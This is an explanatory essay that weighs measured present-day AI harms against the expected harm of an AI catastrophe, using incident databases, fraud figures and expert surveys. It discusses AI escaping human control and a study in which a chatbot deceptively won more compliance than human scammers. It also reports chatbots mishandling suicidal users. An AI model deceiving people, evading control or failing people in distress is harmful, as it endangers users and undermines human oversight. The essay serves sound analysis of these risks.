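# Do present-day AI harms outweigh the risk of AI catastrophe in expected terms?

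## What is being compared, and who says present-day harms are larger?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already hurts people. Police arrest the wrong person because of a faulty face-recognition match, tax offices demand money back from families because a program has scored them as likely cheats, and swindlers and propagandists have cheap new tools. Many researchers also fear that more capable systems could escape human control, or help someone start a disaster, and kill millions of people or everyone. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation belongs mostly to a field called AI ethics, and work on loss of control mostly to AI safety. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the difference as mostly one of emphasis, but people in the two fields have quarrelled for a decade over which worry should come first.

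AI ethicists and their allies tend to say that the harm already happening should take priority. Sometimes they mean that it is larger, which one can try to test if present-day and catastrophic harms can be measured on the same scale.

### A common scale

The usual way to compare a sure harm with a possible one is by expected harm: multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability, then add up the results. With invented numbers:

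- A harm that kills 10,000 people every year without fail: 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 expected deaths a year.
- A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 100 million: 100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 expected deaths a year.

By this calculation, the disaster's expected harm is ten times larger, although in about nine centuries out of ten nobody would die from it. The two harms would be equal if the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, which is called the break-even probability. The periods must also match, so a probability for the next ten years should be compared with ten years of present-day harm.

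Present-day harm is harm from AI systems already in use, whether or not anyone has measured it. The definition includes unmeasured harm because much of the harm is spread across many people, often in amounts too small for anyone to notice case by case. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, cite a 2013 study by Sweeney in which Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for a criminal-records search than searches for names common among white people. One such advertisement does almost no harm, but millions of them, seen by employers and landlords, might do a good deal, and the people harmed would never know to complain.

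A tail risk, by contrast, is the chance of an outcome far worse than the usual range. Nobody can estimate that chance from ordinary experience, and people who work on the same machine can give very different estimates. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told the investigating commission that they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, retell the case as a warning about AI.

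"Catastrophe" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Authors use thresholds from one million to 800 million deaths, so a probability of catastrophe is of little use without its threshold. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. It differs from other catastrophes in that humanity as a whole could not recover. If a disaster killed 800 million people, roughly nine in ten would survive, and they or their descendants could rebuild, which would be impossible after extinction. Some AI ethicists use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of a particular person or community, so they and people who use the narrower definition can misunderstand each other.

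Harms such as a wrongful arrest or a stolen pension are hard to measure in deaths. Governments face the same problem when they decide how much to spend on crash barriers, and they handle it with the value of a statistical life, a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and the United States uses a figure of about $10 million. The same figure can convert money into deaths, so a billion dollars lost to fraud counts as the equivalent of 100 deaths. Analysts convert illness and other losses in similar ways. The method is crude, because it treats ten million people losing a dollar each as equal to one person being killed, which many readers will find absurd, and it leaves out injustice unless someone assigns it a dollar value.

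### Three claims that travel together

The complaint that AI's real harms matter more than a hypothetical catastrophe can mean at least three things, and writers often switch between them within a paragraph.

The size claim is that present-day harms add up to more than the expected harm of an AI catastrophe. Testing it means estimating how much harm AI causes now, how likely a catastrophe is and how much humanity would lose in one, then comparing the present and expected harms on a common scale. People can reach the size claim because they think present-day harm is enormous or because they think the chance of catastrophe is close to zero. The second reason is more common. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, the expected harm of a catastrophe is so small that even a single wrongful arrest outweighs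 it.

The evidence claim is that present-day harms deserve priority because people know far more about them, regardless of which total is larger. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) make a related argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They allow that recent progress may have raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but write that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent". They think runaway AI probably depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, whereas governments and companies can reduce present-day harms now. They add that a society that will not do the hard work on its current problems has little reason to trust itself with later ones. Neither argument requires present-day harms to be larger in total, but both depend on whether a small, uncertain chance of an enormous loss should count in full and, more fundamentally,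 on whether expected harm is the right basis for priorities at all.

The distraction argument is that talk of catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present-day harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, so it could be true or false whichever danger is greater. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments on whether concern about catastrophe has this effect. What anyone should do about it depends on how much harm the next unit of money or work would prevent on each problem, which can't be settled by the total size of either one.

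### From a blind spot to an extinction statement

In a 2016 *Nature* article, Crawford and Calo complained that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms. Crawford had called superintelligence "a distraction" in an earlier newspaper piece, as Baum (2016) noted. One of their examples was a program for predicting complications in pneumonia patients, which advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although asthma puts such patients at high risk. The program had learned from records in which asthma patients rarely appeared among those who needed further care, because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care. They also cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white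 defendants.

Crawford and Calo's main point was that there were no agreed methods for assessing the sustained effects of such systems on human populations, which explains why they did not offer a total. In 2016 there was good evidence that present-day harms existed but poor evidence of their size. That makes it harder to support the claim that present-day harms are larger, and it somewhat weakens the claim that they are better evidenced.

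The dispute reached a mass audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren’t binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). The research cited in the letter included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed recommendations they supported, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. According to the summary of their reply in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*,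 they trace the harms to "the acts of people and corporations" and ask regulators for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Her argument is about who bears the harm, which a sum of expected deaths doesn't account for.

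Two months later, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed the most famous text in the dispute, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reported in full in Goudarzi, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which made it easy for critics to ask why they were building the technology. The statement includes no probability and no comparison with harms already under way. Hinton has made that comparison elsewhere, in a remark that Häggström quotes. He calls the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but adds that bias and discrimination need urgent attention too.

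A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly replied with a rule from safety engineering that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Like an expected-harm calculation, this rule considers both severity and probability, but it does not multiply them. They also suggested a very crude ceiling for an acceptable risk from species-threatening AI of about one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. Their rule shows why a low probability alone is not enough to dismiss a catastrophe. It does not show that the risk of catastrophe outweighs the present-day harms that concerned *Nature*'s editors, and Price and Connelly did not try to show that.

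That August, the sociologist Alex Hanna and Bender published the bluntest statement of the critics' case, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, in Scientific American. They list harms including wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. They call AI's potential to wipe out humanity "imagined", which leaves no catastrophic risk to weigh against these harms. They also argue that policy should rest on solid research into actual harms, and that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention" by talking about existential risk. Their case depends on the claim that the risk is imagined, which they support mainly by arguing that language models produce fluent text with no understanding and no ability to reason. That view was contested when they wrote and is harder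 to defend now. Even Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who shares their impatience with doom talk, calls AI "a superhuman researcher at this point".

Two days before Hanna and Bender's piece appeared, two volunteers who had helped draft the extinction statement and gather its signatures replied to the critics in TIME. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) said the objection they heard most was the distraction argument. They called the choice between the two concerns a false dichotomy because the harms share two root causes. The first is that nobody knows how to build systems that reliably do what their designers intend. For example, a health-care program meant to allocate care by need used past spending as a proxy for need, and it discriminated against black patients because less money had been spent on them. The second is competitive pressure with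 little accountability. The Dutch tax administration replaced human judgment with risk profiles in the name of efficiency, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan argued that the same two problems in a more powerful system could lead to human marginalization or extinction.

Their remedies include independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over computing power and data, and more money for safety and the study of social impacts. This is a decent answer to the distraction argument, though they grant that work on the two problems sometimes differs. It does not answer the claim about size, since two harms can share a cause and still differ a millionfold.

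### The dispute in 2026

The argument intensified again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a colleague there, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. The critics who responded to them are more varied than those of 2023.

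Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has long been sceptical of the AI industry's claims. Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter but not the extinction statement, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). Responding to Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says that AI is already causing harm and that nobody has carefully explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting humans gone to killing every last one. Marcus also argues that doom talk increases the danger as well as distracting from it, because investors hear "it could kill us all" and send billions, which over a decade has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Marcus does not dismiss serious risks, however, and in October 2026 warned that AI would cost lives and called for more regulation, according to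 Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), insists that flawed systems are doing immense harm long before a superintelligence exists, though he does not dismiss the future danger from one either. One of his examples shows how the two categories overlap. In spring 2026 a US military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot invented components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials saw the mistake. Any harm the system did was present-day harm, because it was in ordinary use. But the worst outcome was a war between nuclear powers, a tail risk that could have passed any threshold for catastrophe. A comparison of expected harms has to assign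 a near miss like this to one category to avoid counting it twice.

The science writer Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, declines to calculate expected harms. Ball says the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", because the AI industry has set the terms of debate and journalists accept its staff as the experts on what its products will do to the world. Mollick takes nearly the opposite view. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mollick says that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse" and objects only that it gets so much attention that too little is left for jobs and schools. This view is compatible with believing that catastrophe carries the larger expected harm.

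Few of these critics have stated the size claim as an explicit calculation, so the comparison of expected harms is partly a reconstruction of what they would have to believe. Present-day harms are larger when H > p × L, where H is the harm AI does over some period, p is the probability of catastrophe in the same period and L is the loss if it happens. If several catastrophes are possible, the right-hand side is a sum. Bristow and colleagues suggest where the two camps would disagree. They say AI ethicists generally treat the chance of an uncontrollable AI as negligible for the foreseeable future, which makes p tiny. They say ethicists also tend to hold egalitarian values, or values that put the worst-off first, and so might reject the formula even if both camps agreed on p. Bristow and colleagues also warn that many people fit neither camp, and Marcus and Mollick are examples.

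The reconstruction may therefore be unfair to a critic like Ball, who never meant to make a claim about quantities, but it is fair to anyone who says that present-day harms are the greater threat, because "greater" has to mean greater in some respect. Crawford and Calo could find no agreed method for measuring H, even though it looks like the easiest of the three quantities to find, since the harm is already happening and its victims can describe it.

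## How much harm does AI cause now?

No public body keeps a general register of AI harm, so anyone who wants a total has to assemble it from crime complaints, court cases, payroll records and audits. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a paper on legal accountability, concludes that every report of harm is "a floor rather than a measurement". Some harm does go unreported, but AI may not cause more harm than the reports add up to, because swindlers, recruiters and armies would have done some of the recorded damage without it. Some of the systems that hurt people also protect people, so gross harm (all the harm the systems cause) can be much larger than net harm (that total minus the harm they prevent).

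### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The database's editors review cases drawn largely from journalism. The OECD keeps a second list, which gathers news reports automatically in several languages and reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. The AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and conspicuous events, and both lists depend on journalists noticing incidents.

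The first list grew by 55% in a year, but this does not show that AI became 55% more harmful. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use hurts someone. These factors can rarely be separated, but they can be for driverless cars, because US regulators require operators to report crashes. Reported crashes nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, and most involved damage to property. But the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from roughly 9.4 to 5.4. If human drivers would have crashed more often over the same 187 million miles, the cars reduced harm overall, although a database would still show a thousand crashes. Mengesha and colleagues say that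 a full analysis needs this comparison, but they do not attempt it.

Regulators collect reports on few other kinds of AI harm. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and only very severe events.

A single database entry can represent one person or a hundred thousand. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had mishandled talk of suicide or self-harm. They found 12 entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these came from two entries that described general patterns, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

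Severity is even harder to measure. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) note in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* that harm data are typically ordinal and have several dimensions. An editor can rank a wrongful arrest above a leaked address, for example, but can't say how many leaked addresses equal one arrest. They adapt the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to find the categories in which severe harm is most concentrated. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms score highest. This may help a regulator decide where to look first, but one can't add up ranks to get total harm.

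*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts the number of people with documented harm from individual and local AI failures at "anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands". That range is reasonable for documented cases, but it is almost certainly too low as an estimate of how many people AI has harmed, because it leaves out most diffuse harm, such as harm to a job applicant who never learns that a program rejected the application.

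### Fraud

Fraud has better figures than any other category because victims can state their loss in dollars. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes complaints from the American public, counted those that mentioned AI for the first time in its report on 2025. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) gives the count as 22,364, with losses of about $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.877 billion in losses the center recorded from all internet crime.

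Of the $893 million, $632 million was lost to fake investments. Forged business emails accounted for about $30 million, romance scams $19 million, bogus job applicants $13 million, and "distress" calls, in which scammers use a cloned voice to beg a relative for money, $5 million. People aged 60 and over lost the most. They filed 3,143 of the complaints, about 14%, but bore $352 million of the losses, according to PPC Land, an average of about $112,000 each.

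iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI says the $893 million may be too low. The figure can be read as a floor because a complaint counts as AI-related only if the victim noticed the AI and mentioned it. Many victims don't even notice the fraud. When the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency schemes in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed. People who don't know they are being scammed are unlikely to know whether a language model wrote the messages they received.

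Most victims also never complain to the authorities. How far to scale up for this is a matter of method, and the methods disagree badly:

- Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies the FBI's figures by about seven. AI-enabled fraud then comes to $6.3 billion.
- Stop Scams Alliance and Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) rests on a survey of more than 5,100 adults. Its total is only 3.3 times the FBI's, and the same factor would put AI-enabled fraud at about $2.9 billion.
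- The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, estimated that people aged 60 and over lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to all fraud in 2024, as ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* reported. The two ends differ eightfold for one age group in one country.

The lower multiplier seems safer for estimating money lost. In the Gallup survey, victims reported only 13% of scams to the Trade Commission or federal police, which would suggest a factor of nearly eight. But the median loss was $500, and someone who has lost $112,000 has far more reason to report it, so unreported frauds are probably smaller on average than reported ones. These adjustments don't account for AI that victims failed to recognise, which could raise the figure several times over.

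All of these numbers describe fraud in which criminals used AI, some of which would have happened anyway. Losses reported to the FBI rose from roughly $4 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2025). They had already reached about $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Cryptocurrency and industrial-scale scam compounds were driving the growth before criminals had good chatbots. In Australia, reported losses rose 7.8% in 2025 and the median loss fell, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting Scams Report*, while losses reported to the FBI rose by about 26%. Criminals could use the same AI tools against people in both countries, so something else probably explains much of the difference.

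*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, in which a scammer spends weeks winning someone's affection before proposing an investment. Language models were already widely used. About 87% of the staff, many of them trafficking victims, found targets and built trust by text message, which a model can also do. The researchers then had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was a machine. Participants trusted the machine more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human operator's. The sample is very small, and complying with a researcher's request is very different from handing over one's savings. Still, the result suggests that AI can make scams more successful as well as cheaper. AI might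 also reduce the demand for forced labour while increasing the number of people robbed, which would make its net harm hard to work out.

### Turning stolen money into lives

At $10 million per life, the $893 million in reported losses is equivalent to about 89 deaths, and the Consumer Federation's $6.3 billion figure to 630. The average loss per complaint is about $40,000, equivalent to 0.004 deaths.

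The conversion can both overstate and understate the harm. Theft moves money from one person to another, so an economist who counted everybody's welfare equally would subtract the thief's gain from the victim's loss and find a much smaller harm. Few people would accept that, and it ignores what the victim loses besides money. In the Gallup survey, 46% of victims reported moderate or severe financial hardship, and 73% of adults in affected households said the scam had damaged their mental health or wellbeing. Losing $500 also hurts a poor household more than a rich one, which a fixed rate of harm per dollar can't reflect.

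The problem is worse across countries, because people in poorer countries can pay much less for safety than Americans can. If an analyst used $1 million per life for a poor country, each dollar stolen there would count for ten times as many death-equivalents as under the American figure. Applying the American figure everywhere makes poor people's losses count for almost nothing, but using local figures has an uglier implication, since it assigns a lower dollar value to lives in poorer countries.

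An analyst can put a price on humiliation and lost rights by asking what people would pay to avoid a false accusation, or by looking at what courts award. Some philosophers, though, hold that such wrongs don't belong in a sum of welfare. These wrongs make up most of the next category.

### Discrimination and false accusation

Recent evidence on hiring is better than what Crawford and Calo had in 2016. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and Bana (2026) obtained records of 4 million job applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. They checked each position for adverse impact, the American legal term for a selection process that passes one group at a substantially lower rate than another. Of the applications from black candidates, 25.87% went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on black candidates. The corresponding figure for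 Asian candidates was 14.74%.

Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than one would expect by chance. A vendor whose software screens applicants for many firms can shut someone out of a good part of the labour market, rather than out of a single firm as a prejudiced recruiter can. AI adds this harm even if each decision is no more biased than the human decision it replaced.

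It is hard to say whether the decisions are more biased than human recruiters' would have been, because the records don't show what recruiters would have done with the same applications. They would not have been neutral. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers and found, in a 2022 paper, that a distinctively black name lowered the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the same design to 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs of résumés per model for race alone, and describes the evidence on discrimination by such models as thin. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes a biased tool from a biased outcome, since a person later in the process can correct the tool's bias or add to it.

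Nobody yet has a credible estimate of the wages that people lose to biased screening software, let alone of how much more or less they would lose with human recruiters. The courts may produce a figure before researchers do. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against black, female and older applicants.

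The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, one of Brauner and Chan's examples, is unusual in having a list of victims. For more than a decade, the tax office falsely accused parents of fraud, cut off their benefits and demanded back everything they had received. By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward and 33,335 had passed a first check, which entitled each of them to €30,000, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The state also took on €887 million of parents' debts, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024).

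Even this count is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the matter, reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). If that is true, the victim count in Europe's best-documented case of algorithmic injustice may be wrong by tens of thousands, even after years of individual checks.

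The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was partly an AI harm. The tax office used a risk-scoring model, which Amnesty International described in 2021 as a self-learning system, to choose whom to investigate, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. But a parliamentary inquiry blamed the state as a whole. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) quotes its finding that those in power were "blind to people, blind to justice". The model helped pick the families, and officials then demanded total repayment with almost no appeal. Officials working from a list of dual nationals could have done much of the same damage without the model, though more slowly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised false welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, is a clearer case of simple automation. Counting both scandals in full would therefore overstate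 the harm from AI, though at least part of the Dutch one belongs in the total.

The 33,335 payments of €30,000 come to about €1 billion, and the debts bring the total to about €1.9 billion, or roughly $2 billion. At $10 million per death, that is equivalent to 200 deaths over more than a decade, or fewer than 20 a year. This estimate clearly leaves out some of the harm. The Government of the Netherlands' *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023) acknowledges that some of these parents also had their children taken into care.

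Wrongful arrests through face recognition are a grave harm on which there is almost no data. Mengesha and colleagues cite ten cases that the American Civil Liberties Union had documented in eight states by the end of 2024, about two a year. Several federal agencies had together run about 60,000 face recognition searches by April 2023, but state and local police, who do most of the searching, publish no comparable totals. Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate the true number of wrongful arrests, which could be close to the documented number or hundreds of times larger.

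### Work

Job loss could easily be the largest present-day harm in monetary terms, and researchers disagree about whether it has begun. In the 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the largest American payroll firm to follow workers in occupations with different exposure to AI. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to the least exposed, even after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Software developers and customer-service staff were among those affected. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

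*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no such effect in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than about 1%. The two findings can both be true, since a firm can stop hiring juniors without changing its current workers' pay. But both rest on data from 2025 or earlier, when AI systems could do much less work unsupervised than they can now, so neither is a reliable guide to AI's effects on work at the end of 2026.

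Job losses are also hard to attribute to AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had over-hired during the pandemic cut back in the same months that chatbots arrived. Most of the young people affected were not hired in the first place, and they can't know whether AI was the reason. AI also benefits customers when it makes a service cheaper, and it benefits some workers. The total gains might well exceed the losses, but young programmers left without jobs would still be worse off.

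If AI cost a million workers $20,000 each in a year, the total loss would be $20 billion, or 2,000 death-equivalents. That is more than 20 times the fraud in the FBI's count. Nobody has shown whether the actual loss is that large.

### Misinformation

Chatbots can shift voters' preferences. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had American voters talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The bot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

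This persuasion took place under favorable conditions, because the participants had agreed to argue with an AI. A campaign could affect an election only if it also reached enough undecided people, the change lasted until they voted, and the other side didn't do the same. No one has firmly established that AI caused any election result. AI persuasion has also done good. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

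The harm from a false belief depends on what the believer then does, which could be nothing, refusing a vaccine, or taking part in a riot. No one can yet credibly convert the measured persuasion into lives or dollars. The most likely harm in any one country in any one year is probably small, with a slim chance that AI tips a close election and changes a great deal.

### Deaths and injuries

OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by that December, so this would be well over a million people a week. This does not mean that the chatbot made them suicidal, since about one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide over a year, and any product with that many users will have many who are in distress.

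Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations in the United States involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They took the number of American users of all chatbots, applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure, and multiplied by the share of poor responses that they inferred from OpenAI's own tests: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They arrived at about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to a third, but the total grew because the number of conversations about suicide tripled, to about 12 million.

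The estimate of four million bad conversations makes the strong assumption that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, including the companion apps popular with teenagers, who account for most of the high-profile suicide cases. A poor response also need not lead to a death. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's list, the researchers found one American suicide for 2024 and, for 2025, three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm involving four people. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* mentions dozens of lawsuits that connect chatbots with suicide or psychotic breakdown. Nobody knows what share of the four million conversations ended in a death that would not otherwise have happened. One in 100,000 would mean 40 American deaths in 2025, and one in 10,000 would mean 400. One in 1,000 would mean 4,000, about a twelfth of all suicides in the country, which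 seems too many to have escaped notice. Chatbots must also have talked some people out of suicide, but nobody has counted those cases.

Data centres contribute to deaths from air pollution because they draw electricity from plants that burn coal and gas, and keep diesel generators for emergencies. These deaths can be modelled, but no individual death can be traced to a data centre, so none will appear in an incident database. Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, in *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), used a standard government model to project about 1,300 premature deaths from this pollution in the United States in 2030, with a total health cost of more than $20 billion a year. The projection covers all data centres, many of which store photographs or run payrolls. The harm from AI today must be smaller than these figures, though it is growing quickly.

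Military use could account for most of the harm AI causes now. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target and knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

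If the officers' account is right, the errors alone would affect 3,700 people, not counting the families killed in strikes on their homes. But an army can find thousands of targets without AI, as armies have before. AI may have made the bombing faster and much larger, or it may have given a scientific look to decisions that commanders would have made anyway. It could have added tens of thousands of deaths or almost none, and the people best placed to know have strong reasons not to disclose it.

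### Is there a total?

Nobody has published a defensible world total, so the best we can do is give a rough range and state the assumptions. In the table below, the low column includes only recorded or modelled harm, mostly in the United States, with zero where no usable figure exists. The high column contains guesses that are hard to rule out. Both columns are in death-equivalents per year for about 2025, valuing a life at $10 million.

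| Category | Low | High | Assumption behind the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 89 | 11,000 | AI causes a quarter of $442 billion in scam losses across 42 countries |
| Chatbots and self-harm | 4 | 2,200 | 22 million bad conversations worldwide, one in 10,000 of them fatal |
| Air pollution | 100 | 2,000 | World deaths from AI already exceed the 2030 projection for all US data centres |
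| Lost work | 0 | 10,000 | 5 million workers lose $20,000 each |
| Discrimination and false accusation | 0 | 2,000 | 20 million people lose $1,000 each |
| Military targeting | 0 | 20,000 | AI adds 20,000 deaths that commanders would not otherwise have caused |
| Total | about 200 | about 47,000 | |

The $442 billion figure is from Feedzai (2025) and is based on a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey of 46,000 adults, described in *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025). Feedzai co-published the survey and sells fraud-detection software. The figure is probably too high, since 23% of adults in the survey had lost money to a scam within a year, while Gallup found that 6% of Americans had been victims. The estimate of 22 million conversations assumes that ChatGPT users outside the United States, about 82% of the total, fare the same as American users. The low estimate for air pollution assumes that AI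 accounts for less than a tenth of the 2030 projection.

The total leaves out misinformation because any number for it would be made up. It also leaves out humiliation, lost privacy and the breakup of families, which the Dutch case shows can matter more to the victims than the money. Giving these harms a high weight could raise the total well above 47,000.

Both columns leave out AI's benefits, which would lower the totals. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so if AI in cars prevented even 1% of those deaths, it would save 12,000 lives, more than the high figure for fraud. Net harm could easily be negative. Leaving out the benefits therefore favours the claim that present-day harms are larger, but it is the right choice if the question is how much harm there is to prevent, since a safer car does nothing for the victim of a scam. Of the 47,000 in the high column,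 41,000 come from military targeting, fraud and lost work, and all three figures depend almost entirely on how much AI added to the harm people were already doing to one another.

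## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and how reliable are the estimates?

Present-day harms outweigh the risk of catastrophe only if p × L is less than H, and people disagree most about p, the probability of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, believes it is effectively zero. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can estimate p from past cases. Every published figure is a person's or group's judgment, and its reliability depends on who gave it and on the exact question.

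### The published estimates

The most quoted figures come from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Each researcher answered one of three questions about the probability of AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5% for both questions about future AI advances in general, one of which set a time limit of 100 years, and 10% for the question about humans being unable to control advanced AI.

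Taken together, these answers are incoherent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction and can't be more likely than all of the ways combined. No individual researcher made this mistake, since each saw only one version of the question. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, which suggests that many respondents had no firm number in mind. The mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, far above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Anyone who wants a single p for an expected-harm calculation has to choose between the two, and choosing the mean more than triples the result.

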